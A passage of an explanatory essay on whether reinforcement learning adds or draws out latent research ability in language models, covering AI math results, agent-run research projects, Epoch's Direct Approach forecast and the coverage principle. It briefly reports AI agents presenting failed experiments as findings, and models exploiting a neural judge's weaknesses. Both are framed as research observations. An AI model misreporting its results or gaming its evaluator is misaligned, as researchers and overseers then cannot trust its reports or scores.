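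Experts are falling behind in checking the new results. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain algorithms must be. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining the disproof, but that they and a colleague stressed that their involvement does not certify it. Another claim, in mathematical physics, rests on a 1,147-page proof that OpenAI has withheld while a committee of physicists studies it.

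The manuscripts may also contain the first hint that a model can choose research questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the problems itself, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of questions so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, we would still need to know how many dull or hopeless questions the model posed for each good one, and OpenAI has not published the problems that went unsolved.

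### Agents on whole projects

In mathematics, a researcher can give a model a precise statement to work on, but most other research starts with something vaguer. Kirgis and colleagues tested how AI agents handle this kind of research by giving them the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for.

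For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. One paper scored 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other scored 1, a strong rejection.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents struggled to interpret their results. They tested promising ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, abandoned them after weak results, and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper on tabular data, objected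 that the agent had made "a huge leap" by trying a few signals inside the model and concluding that no useful signal existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

A separate agent reviewed each of the agents' drafts, seeing only the finished paper, and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but it listed them among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

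A reviewer that reliably recognises good research could serve as the missing checker, and developers could train models on its verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't say whether their reviewer qualifies, because both papers it judged were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Testing it would require good papers too. A model trained on its verdicts might also learn to exploit its weaknesses, as DeepSeek found with neural judges.

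Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. Newer models might do better, and the team plans to test some.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, though all the figures are self-reported. It says that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text the agents generate. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful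 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used another AI system to classify the outcomes and counted only tasks whose result that system could determine.

So agents are strong where checkers exist and weak where they don't. We would expect this if RLVR had produced their research skills, but pretraining alone could produce the same pattern, because the web is full of finished code and papers, while people seldom write down why they dropped one idea and kept another. And even if planning is a small share of what OpenAI's agents do, that may only be because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

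### The missing comparison

These results don't show whether reasoning training created the ability or brought out what the base model already had, because none includes a comparison between a trained system and its own base model. All five systems in the Erdős test were finished products. OpenAI has not reported how the base version of its unreleased model does on the 4,000 problems, and Kirgis and colleagues used only trained agents. FunSearch used a model without reasoning training, but did not test the same model after such training.

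The comparison would be fairly simple to set up for the Erdős problems. Both models would get the same conjectures, library of papers, computing power and Lean checker. A base model can't run a three-day project by itself, so a fixed program would have to do some of the organising. It could sample many possible next steps from the model, keep those that Lean accepts, and put them into the next prompt, as FunSearch did with functions. The trained model should also be run with this program, so that the program can't explain any difference between the two models.

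Conjectures 74 and 126 would be the best place to start. Astra solved them in every attempt, so a base model's failure would show a real difference in reliability. On conjecture 548, which Astra solved once in three attempts, both models could easily fail by chance. The base model's training data would also need to predate the solutions. No model that Epoch had evaluated by late October had training data from after June 2026, when all of the 68 were still unsolved, but future base models may have been trained on the solutions.

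If the base model solved conjecture 74 within the budget, the ability was findable before reasoning training. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might solve it with ten or a thousand times the budget. Researchers would have to raise the budget and see whether the base model catches up, as they did with competition problems. A short round of extra training would also show whether the ability was trainable.

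### What each hypothesis can claim

People who think the ability was latent can point to how much of the new work recombines old ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often synthesise existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. Leech and colleagues report that the zeta paper proves a new sieve but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. A network trained on most of mathematics may contain thousands of unused combinations like this. FunSearch shows that a model without reasoning training can produce a new result when its proposals are combined with search and a checker. On this view, RLVR mostly taught the models to search long enough to find such combinations.

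The argument that reinforcement learning added an ability rests on the length of the task. Astra spent at least 15 hours on each of the two conjectures it solved in the official run. If a proof takes 200 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete it about once in 28,500 attempts. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it in 13% of attempts. FunSearch's functions were short, so its success is weak evidence about whether a base model could do the longer task.

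Lean weakens this argument, because it can check each lemma as soon as the model has proved it. Given a list of the right 200 lemmas, a model that proves each one 95% of the time would need only about 211 tries, so both models would finish. The disagreement therefore depends on where the list comes from. If a base model often proposes the right lemmas, search and a proof assistant could do most of what training does. If it rarely does, training on completed proofs may have added the part of mathematics that Litt finds hardest. The experiments on combining skills give some support to the second possibility, since models that had learned each skill separately often could not combine them.

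Differences between models don't show whether reinforcement learning added an ability or drew out a latent one. Astra solved two conjectures where four other strong models solved none, but its developers have not said how much of the improvement came from pretraining. The same problem applies to OpenAI's statement, reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, that a model resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". This would be strong evidence for an added ability if the model had failed on those problems at the start of the month despite many attempts, but OpenAI did not report such a test.

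Most likely, pretraining supplied most of the ideas, and later training supplied much of the skill of combining them over long stretches of work. A single well-run comparison with a base model could overturn this conclusion.

### Prompting with nothing to select the good attempt

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results in the 722 manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent. At first, the manuscripts seem to fulfill the old hope that a prompt could get a language model to write as a superior author would.

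But a lot of selection took place before and after that prompt. Beforehand, OpenAI's models go through reinforcement learning. Afterwards, OpenAI chose 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, and Lean confirmed some of the proofs. Someone who received all the model's answers unsorted would have had to work out which few hundred to believe.

FunSearch's model had no such training, so its evaluator had to compensate by scoring about a million samples. Without the evaluator, FunSearch would have produced only a large number of short programs, nearly all worse than the existing record. A base model prompted without a checker has neither that training nor an evaluator to select for good outputs, and none of the successes described here came about under those conditions.

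None of these projects tried prompting alone with a strong modern base model, so they don't prove that it must fail. The question matters most for work like the two NeurIPS projects, where experts rejected papers produced even by trained agents with detailed instructions and a critical reviewer. A base model prompted to continue a brilliant paper on the same research question would have to choose sound experiments and identify weak results without further training or a checker. It also couldn't run the experiments, so its results section would be a prediction of what such a paper might report.

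## What do forecasts based on pretraining loss assume about latent ability?

A base model writes a research paper by predicting what such a paper would contain. Some forecasts assume that if nobody could tell a model's papers from those of human scientists, the model could do what the scientists do. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, falls predictably as developers use more computing power. A forecaster who knew how low the loss had to be for that could therefore estimate how much computing power it would take and when somebody would have it.

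Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) developed the best-known version of this idea, the Direct Approach, at the research organisation Epoch. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, they tried to bound the computing power needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### How long an ideal judge needs

The method starts from a scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to the results of training several hundred language models:

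L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the training data grows, so together they are the reducible loss. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

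DeepMind's published constants for the loss formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D), so the second term is 0.084 and the third is 0.163. Chinchilla's reducible loss is the sum of these two terms, about 0.25 nats per token.

Barnett and Besiroglu interpret E as the entropy of text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The reducible loss is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between human text, p, and the model, q:

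KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

This number also measures how easily a judge can tell a person's writing from the model's. Suppose the judge knows exactly how likely each would be to write every token. If the next token has a 2% chance of coming from the person and a 1% chance of coming from the model, reading it doubles the odds that the person wrote the text. Each token multiplies the odds by a factor like this, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor when a person is the author.

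The judge starts with even odds and stops at 9 to 1 in either direction, which corresponds to 90% confidence. Since ln 9 is 2.20, the judge ends 2.20 nats on the correct side nine times out of ten and 2.20 nats on the wrong side once. On average, that is 1.76 nats of evidence for the truth. Each token supplies 0.25 nats, so the judge needs about seven tokens to identify Chinchilla. For a confidence level γ, the general formula is

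expected tokens ≈ (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / reducible loss.

The figure of seven tokens is rough because the formula assumes that the statistics of language settle down over long stretches, and seven tokens is short. Pretraining loss also measures only how well the model predicts human text. When the model writes the text, the relevant quantity is the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), which could be much larger if the model sometimes writes things that no person would. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) treats the divergence as equal in both directions, which is reasonable only when the model's distribution is already close to that of human text.

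### How long a human judge needs

No person knows the exact probability of every token, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge gains evidence more slowly than the ideal judge by a constant "slowdown factor". If that factor is 50, a person would need about 360 tokens, roughly a page of text, to identify Chinchilla.

They define a model's k-performance as the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably distinguish the model from a human expert at the same task. In their example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster judge. Nearly all games end sooner, so the judge could rarely identify the program from one game. They conclude that the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

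The same reasoning gives a target for research papers. The reducible loss must be 50 × 1.76/10,000, or about 0.009 nats per token, for a human judge with a slowdown of 50 to need 10,000 tokens. That is about 1/28 of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

The slowdown factor is mostly guesswork. Epoch's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290, based on a poll of Epoch's staff. Liu derived a lower figure from "Human or Not?", an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after their partner had written an estimated 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with the loss the scaling law predicts for GPT-4 and estimated a slowdown of 5 to 14. However, the game used several models, and GPT-4 had been trained further after pretraining, so its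 pretraining loss may be a poor guide to how it chats.

### From a loss to a date

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, often called FLOP. If developers divide them between model size and data in the best way, the published constants give

reducible loss ≈ 1,070/C^0.154,

where C is the number of operations. Halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times as much computing power. Reaching 0.009 nats would take about 10^33 operations, roughly two billion times as many as Chinchilla's training used.

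Because the exponent is so small, modest changes in the assumptions have large effects. Lowering the slowdown from 50 to 10 raises the requirement about 36,000-fold. Epoch therefore used a wide distribution for the slowdown and another for the required k-performance, with an 80% range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The k-performance distribution is loosely based on the length of a scientific paper, which averages about 5,600 tokens.

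Epoch adjusted the resulting distribution of computing requirements in two ways. It lowered the probability of requirements near 10^25 operations, because training runs of that size had not produced transformative AI. Because the method gives an upper bound rather than a best guess, Epoch also moved every requirement two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^33 became about 10^30.7. It then projected spending on training, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms, and counted transformative AI as achieved once available computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, exceeded the requirement.

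The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch says these results follow from its extrapolations and are not its staff's overall views. An earlier version from May 2023 had a median of 2036.

Liu used the same scaling law as Epoch but concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT. With a slowdown of 10, he calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to write a convincing 4,000-word paper would cost about 200 years of world economic output. The two results are compatible because Liu kept algorithms and prices fixed, while Epoch expected both to improve quickly. Epoch's 2029 forecast depends mostly on those expected improvements rather than on anything the scaling law shows about language models.

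Many forecasters evidently doubted some part of the Direct Approach model. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* used forecasts from a tournament on existential risks as inputs to the model. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. With the experts' inputs, the model gave 65%, while the experts themselves gave 16%.

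### Refitting the scaling law

In April 2024, researchers at Epoch tried to replicate DeepMind's fit using data they recovered from a graph in DeepMind's paper. They found that DeepMind's formula did not fit the data well and that its margins of error were implausibly narrow, according to *Now this is forecasting* (2024), a guide to the method from the research group Convergence Analysis. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 data points, but DeepMind probably had about 400.

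The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table shows what they change.

| | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's total loss | 1.94 nats | 1.97 nats |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.25 nats | 0.16 nats |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 7 | 11 |
| Operations needed for 0.009 nats | about 10^33 | about 6 × 10^30 |

The two formulas nearly agree about Chinchilla's total loss, which researchers can measure. But they divide it differently between the reducible part and E, and the requirement for a convincing paper falls about 200-fold. Convergence Analysis also found that the refitted constants brought the forecast dates forward. (Epoch's description of its forecast gives A as 306, which may be a misprint. With that value, Chinchilla's reducible loss would be 0.23.)

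The two values of E differ by 0.13 nats, about 14 times the method's target distance of 0.009 nats from E. The uncertainty in E is therefore much larger than the target distance.

Whether E is the entropy of text is also debatable. In the discussion of Barnett's post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a commenter objected that E is only the lowest loss that one kind of network can approach on one collection of text. Barnett replied that E would match the entropy if the range of possible models were broad enough, but agreed that the networks' limited context windows probably prevent this. If E includes some loss that a better network could remove, a model with zero reducible loss could still be distinguishable from a person.

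### Does indistinguishability imply competence?

Even if its constants were exactly right, the forecast would depend on what Barnett and Besiroglu call their fundamental assumption, that "indistinguishability implies competence". *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) illustrates this with software. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI wrote a code repository, that should be enough to show that the AI can program. The example is convincing because a judge can run the code and would soon be able to tell a repository that doesn't work from an expert's.

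Language models already predict the next token better than people do, so a commenter asked why a particular loss should indicate human-level reasoning. Barnett replied that the method has almost nothing to do with people's skill at predicting tokens and is instead based on whether people could distinguish a model's long texts from human ones.

Research papers fit the assumption less well than code. Another objection in the same discussion was that important new papers go beyond all the previous ones, so they are not typical samples of the literature. A model that matches the existing distribution may only be good at restating what is known. Barnett accepted that this was a good point, but replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts. He also argued that matching the training text does not limit a model to copying it, since GPT-3.5 could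 already write original poems.

The reply accounts for ordinary novelty but not for rare, valuable ideas. Suppose one human paper in 1,000 contains an important new idea, and a model matches human authors except that it almost never writes such a paper. Even an ideal judge would have to read hundreds of papers to notice the difference, because nearly all papers by the model or by humans would lack such an idea. The model would therefore pass a test in which the judge reads only one paper's length of text, yet still lack the ability that makes research transformative.

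A paper also leaves out most of the work behind it. One reader pointed out that the equations describing nature are short, but finding them may require keeping many things in mind for a long time. A 5,600-token paper can result from months of failed attempts that nobody wrote down. Barnett argues that if a model's papers are high-quality and not fraudulent, they presumably come from a process that performs all the necessary steps of research. The difficulty then falls on the judge, who has to know whether the reported experiments took place.

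Experiments make this difficulty worse. If half of all trials of a certain kind of drug succeed, a model that predicts papers perfectly would report success in half of the trials it invents, but readers couldn't learn from those papers whether a particular drug works. Barnett agreed that science requires looking at the world and said that he was mainly forecasting human-level reasoning over long texts. He did not defend the further assumption that transformative AI would follow, and he called it questionable.

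The scaling law describes loss on general internet text, and a model's loss on scientific papers could improve at a different rate. Barnett said he would have liked to use scaling data from scientific tasks but had none. The Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* reports that models' losses on different datasets follow predictable relationships, so forecasters could in principle measure how loss on web text translates into loss on papers. They would then be predicting loss on the relevant text, but this wouldn't show that low loss on papers amounts to research ability.

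### Why the bound may be loose

The Direct Approach needs no assumption about latent ability, but it makes the demanding assumption that the finished model's ordinary samples are as good as human work. Prompting would then be enough to elicit the ability, without further training or a checker to pick out the best attempt. If a model has abilities that its ordinary samples don't show, developers might reach the same performance much sooner than the approach forecasts.

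For this reason, Barnett and Besiroglu claim only an upper bound on the compute needed. Imitating people is one way to match them, but other ways may take less compute. They point out that a program can be excellent at Go without playing like a human. A forecast of 10^33 operations therefore means that this much should be enough, and developers may need less.

Reasoning models clearly show that a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human. R1-Zero far outperformed its base model on the AIME, but its long solutions, with their repeated "wait", don't read like a human contestant's. The RLVR-trained version of Qwen3-4B usually began its solutions with "Alright". If one human solution in 1,000 starts that way, an ideal judge could be almost certain from that word alone that the model wrote the solution. The trained model's k-performance on such solutions would be about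 one token, well below its base model's, even though it solved nearly twice as many AIME problems.

These results don't refute the Direct Approach, because it gives only an upper bound, which leaves room for faster methods. They suggest that the bound is loose, at least for problems with a checker. Reinforcement learning achieved gains that would otherwise have required a model that was better at predicting human solutions, and it may have made the model worse at predicting them.

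Nobody knows how loose the bound is. Epoch thinks it is unlikely to be more than a few powers of ten too high if the current kind of language model remains the dominant approach. Barnett concedes in his post that the true requirement could be so far below the bound that the method would be "fairly useless". In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he said he did not treat the bound as his overall forecast, and estimated the requirement at around 10^32 operations with 2023 algorithms, give or take three powers of ten. He and Besiroglu also proposed testing the bound by calculating it for games such as chess and Go and comparing the results with the computing power developers needed to master those games.

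The bound could also be too low. It is an upper bound only if a model that can write papers indistinguishable from human ones can also do research. If models have to learn from failed attempts and experiments that the literature doesn't record, 10^33 operations of pretraining might not be enough. Reasoning models show that the estimate may be too high for tasks with a checker, but they give no evidence that it is high enough for research that depends on this unrecorded work.

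The looseness does not depend on whether reinforcement learning brings out abilities or adds them, but the correction does. If it brings them out, models have the necessary ability at a higher loss than the Direct Approach requires, and a forecaster could keep using pretraining loss but look for a less demanding threshold. If it adds them, computing power spent on reinforcement learning can replace some of the improvement in prediction, so the threshold would change with the amount and kind of later training. Either correction requires knowing how well a model with a given pretraining loss will perform after that training.

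### Equal loss, different prospects

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that the loss alone can't answer this, because it is an average. What matters for later training is coverage, which is how much probability a model gives to good answers. They define it with a comparison between a model q and a reference source of answers p, such as human experts. For a question x and an answer y drawn from p,

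Cov_N = the probability that p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N.

Despite its name, Cov_N is the share of answers that the model fails to cover, so lower is better. If experts give a particular solution 20% of the time and the model gives it 0.01% of the time, the ratio p/q is 2,000, so the solution counts as missed at N = 1,000 but covered at N = 10,000. The KL divergence of whole answers is the average of ln(p/q), while Cov_N is the share of answers for which p/q is very large.

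Chen and colleagues prove that low values of Cov_N are necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work. In this method, the model makes N attempts and a checker selects the best. With a perfect checker, its success rate is pass@N. They say reinforcement learning seems to need some form of coverage, but nobody has established the minimum.

Two models can have the same loss and very different prospects. Suppose each problem in a test has exactly one correct solution. Model A gives that solution a probability of 1% on every problem. Model B gives it a probability of 100% on half of the problems and 0.01% on the other half. Both models have an average loss of 4.6 nats per solution, which is ln 100 for A and half of ln 10,000 for B.

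| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per solution | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Solved with one attempt | 1% | 50% |
| Solved within 1,000 attempts | Nearly 100% | 55% |
| Missed at N = 10 | 100% | 50% |
| Missed at N = 1,000 | 0% | 50% |
| Unsolved problems with a success within 480 attempts | 99% | 5% |

The last row, which matters for RLVR, leaves out the problems that B always solves and allows 480 attempts at each of the others, equivalent to 30 passes through the training problems with 16 attempts per problem each time. Model A would have a success to learn from on almost every problem, while Model B would have one on about a twentieth of the problems it still needs to learn, unless training on easier problems helped. B looks far better before training, but A could well be ahead afterwards, and the loss predicts neither result.

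Model B is an extreme case. Models from the same family, trained on similar data, probably have similar coverage at the same loss, which would explain why loss is often a good guide to ability. Loss is more likely to mislead when the data changes. Suppose written-out mathematics makes up 0.1% of a model's text, and better data lowers the loss on it by 0.01 nats per token. The overall loss falls by only 0.00001 nats, too little for anyone to notice. But a typical 1,000-token solution gains 10 nats of log-probability, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely. RLVR could then reinforce a solution that no practical number of samples would have found before. This may partly explain why mid-training can have such a large effect on what reinforcement learning achieves.

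### Does lower loss improve coverage?

Chen and colleagues observed the mismatch in small models trained on a graph task. The KL divergence fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. At large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did, so the version with the lowest loss was not necessarily the best one for later training.

There is a mathematical connection between the two. For N of at least e,

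Cov_N ≤ KL/(ln N − 1),

where the KL divergence now covers the whole answer. A low enough loss therefore guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee is very weak for long texts. At the Direct Approach's target of 0.009 nats per token, a 10,000-token paper has a total divergence of about 88 nats. To guarantee that the model misses no more than half of such papers, N would have to be about 10^77.

The guarantee is often far too pessimistic. The main result of *The Coverage Principle* is that training a model to predict the next token can produce good coverage even when the KL divergence is large. Suppose an answer occurs once in 1,000 cases but is absent from the training data. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of the answers. In the graph experiments, the KL divergence at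 the end of training grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage hardly depended on length.

The theory therefore partly supports loss-based forecasts. It explains how pretraining can prepare a model for reinforcement learning without anybody aiming for that. It also shows why the loss alone can't measure how well prepared the model is. The loss can understate this, as with the infinite divergence, or overstate it, as when coverage gets worse while the loss improves.

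Forecasters can't calculate this measure for ordinary text, because nobody knows the true probabilities of human writing. The measure is also based on the probability of whole responses, including every step of the reasoning. A model may reach the right answer by a route that human authors rarely take, so its coverage of correct answers can be better than its coverage of human solutions. On problems with a checker, pass@k directly measures coverage of correct answers.

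The most important limit for research is that Chen and colleagues assume the source of the training text would itself produce a good answer with reasonable probability. If people get a problem right 10% of the time, a model that covers human answers well will also cover correct ones. But nobody has written a correct answer to an open problem, and most of what people would write is wrong. A model could cover human attempts at the problem almost perfectly and still give the solution a negligible probability. It would have to find the solution by combining things people have written about other problems, and we can't tell from the loss or the theorem how likely it is to do that.

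## How should reinforcement learning enter a timeline forecast?

A forecaster who extrapolates pretraining loss also needs a rule for post-training, and the two hypotheses about RLVR lead to different rules.

If reinforcement learning releases latent ability, pretraining limits what a model can do, and later training only brings the model closer to that limit. Reinforcement learning then acts like a multiplier on pretraining compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 1.7 years. If reinforcement learning makes a model as good as one with ten times the pretraining, every milestone arrives that much earlier. This gain happens only once, and progress then returns to the pace of pretraining.

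If reinforcement learning adds ability, the forecast needs a separate term for it. That term depends on how much computing power developers use for reinforcement learning and on the supply of training environments, which are tasks with a way to check the results. Progress could continue for years on an unchanged base model, mostly in fields with good environments, and would slow when either computing power or environments ran short.

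| | Pretraining sets a ceiling | Reinforcement learning adds ability |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning on one base model | Gains shrink towards a fixed limit | Gains continue with more compute and harder tasks |
| A weak base model with a lot of later training | Stays behind a strong one that has had its fill | Can overtake it |
| Pace of progress over time | One jump, then the old rate | A faster rate for as long as the inputs grow |

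### Scores on one scale

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Three pairs of models help separate the effects of later training from those of pretraining.

| Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Gap | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 | Same base model |
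| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025), 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025), 144.8 | 5.7 | Same size and release date |
| GPT-4.5, 137.6 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 12.4 | GPT-5 probably smaller |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so pretraining can't explain the 6.6-point gap between them. Non-reasoning models took about a year to improve by that much. The gap may understate the effect of reinforcement learning, because V3 had already benefited from some reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1. The gap could also overstate the effect, because R1 learned from selected examples as well, and some of its lead comes from writing longer answers.

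The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the difference in compute to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A forecast based on pretraining compute alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. But GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so it may have performed far below what it could have achieved with more post-training. Separating the two hypotheses would require comparing GPT-5 with a version of GPT-4.5 that had the same post-training, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

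### One jump or a faster rate?

Epoch AI also fitted separate trend lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while non-reasoning models gained 6. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. A fixed multiplier would explain that jump, but it would explain the steeper slope only if developers were still approaching the ceiling.

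Whether reinforcement learning brought only a jump or also a steeper slope matters a great deal for distant milestones. Suppose a milestone lay 42 points above the non-reasoning line on that day. At 6 points a year, it would be 7 years away. The jump alone would shorten the wait to 6.2 years, and the jump and the steeper slope together would shorten it to 2.7 years.

The contrast between 14 and 6 points a year is less solid than it looks. Epoch counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning series stops in February 2025 and the two lines mostly cover different periods. The 6-point figure is also an average of uneven growth. Non-reasoning models gained almost nothing between GPT-4 (126.2, March 2023) and Claude 3 Opus (126.5, February 2024), then 11 points in the next year with GPT-4.5 (137.6). Part of this may only mean that GPT-4 was unusually good for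 its date, and its score is uncertain by several points either way, but 11 points a year is still much closer to 14 than to 6.

A different analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The rate of progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so all of it falls before o1-preview. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half of the time. Growth in time horizons may also have sped up before o1-preview. Epoch dates that acceleration to October 2024, but the post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts it in February or March and points out that several models without built-in chains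 of thought are already on the faster trend.

The April date doesn't rule out reasoning training as the cause, because Epoch estimated it by fitting one continuous line with a bend. Such a line can't jump, so a sudden rise in September would pull the bend to an earlier date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump. It compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. Two separate lines did best on three of four measures, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. Epoch cautions that several things changed within the same few months, including how much computing power models use when they answer.

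The three measures that accelerated draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where many answers can be checked automatically. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and its scores rose in a straight line throughout. This would be expected if progress depends on training environments, although only about a year of WeirdML results predate reasoning models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the more basic objection that the size of an ECI point depends on modelling assumptions, so the ECI and the time horizon could both appear to accelerate because of a shared measurement flaw.

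### What reasoning training is worth in pretraining

To include reasoning training in a forecast based on pretraining, one has to convert the improvement it brings into an equivalent increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2023. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique.

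In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have matched the gains from reasoning training in early reasoning models. For a family such as OpenAI's GPT models, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score from pretraining compute. They used the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score, then divided it by the compute of the non-reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, o1 did as well as the curve predicts for a model with about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Estimates for Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training, so the estimated gain was large relative to the added cost.

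The estimate is rough. OpenAI may not have built o1 on GPT-4o, and a large gain can correspond to a pretraining run that would need more text than is available. The gain also differs by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

A forecaster who simply multiplies compute by 10 also assumes that the ceiling model is right. If reinforcement learning adds ability, the gain should grow as developers spend more on it, and a figure from 2025 would soon be too low. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 might show such growth, but Epoch trusts this comparison least because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1.

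### Better training or longer thinking?

Reasoning models also use far more tokens per answer, so a forecast that attributes the whole gain to training will overstate the effect of training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a rough comparison of the two factors because it can answer with or without extended thinking. Epoch found that training and thinking time contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold and the two factors multiply, each contributes a factor of about 3.2. Even this estimate overstates the effect of training, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor with extended thinking off. Turning it on multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20.

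In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, uses OpenAI's published charts to compare the gains from computing power used in reinforcement learning with the gains from computing power used at answer time. He finds that an improvement that takes 100 times as much computing power at answer time takes about 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. On the AIME, either increase would raise a score from 20% to 80%, so each tenfold increase adds about 30 points at answer time and 15 in training. In a web version of the essay, *How well does RL scale*, Ord checks this against OpenAI's chart for o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in training took the score from about 26% to 88%.

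Ord concludes that developers could afford such increases only because they started from very little reinforcement learning, and that most future gains will have to come from longer and more expensive answers. He argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most recent gains already have.

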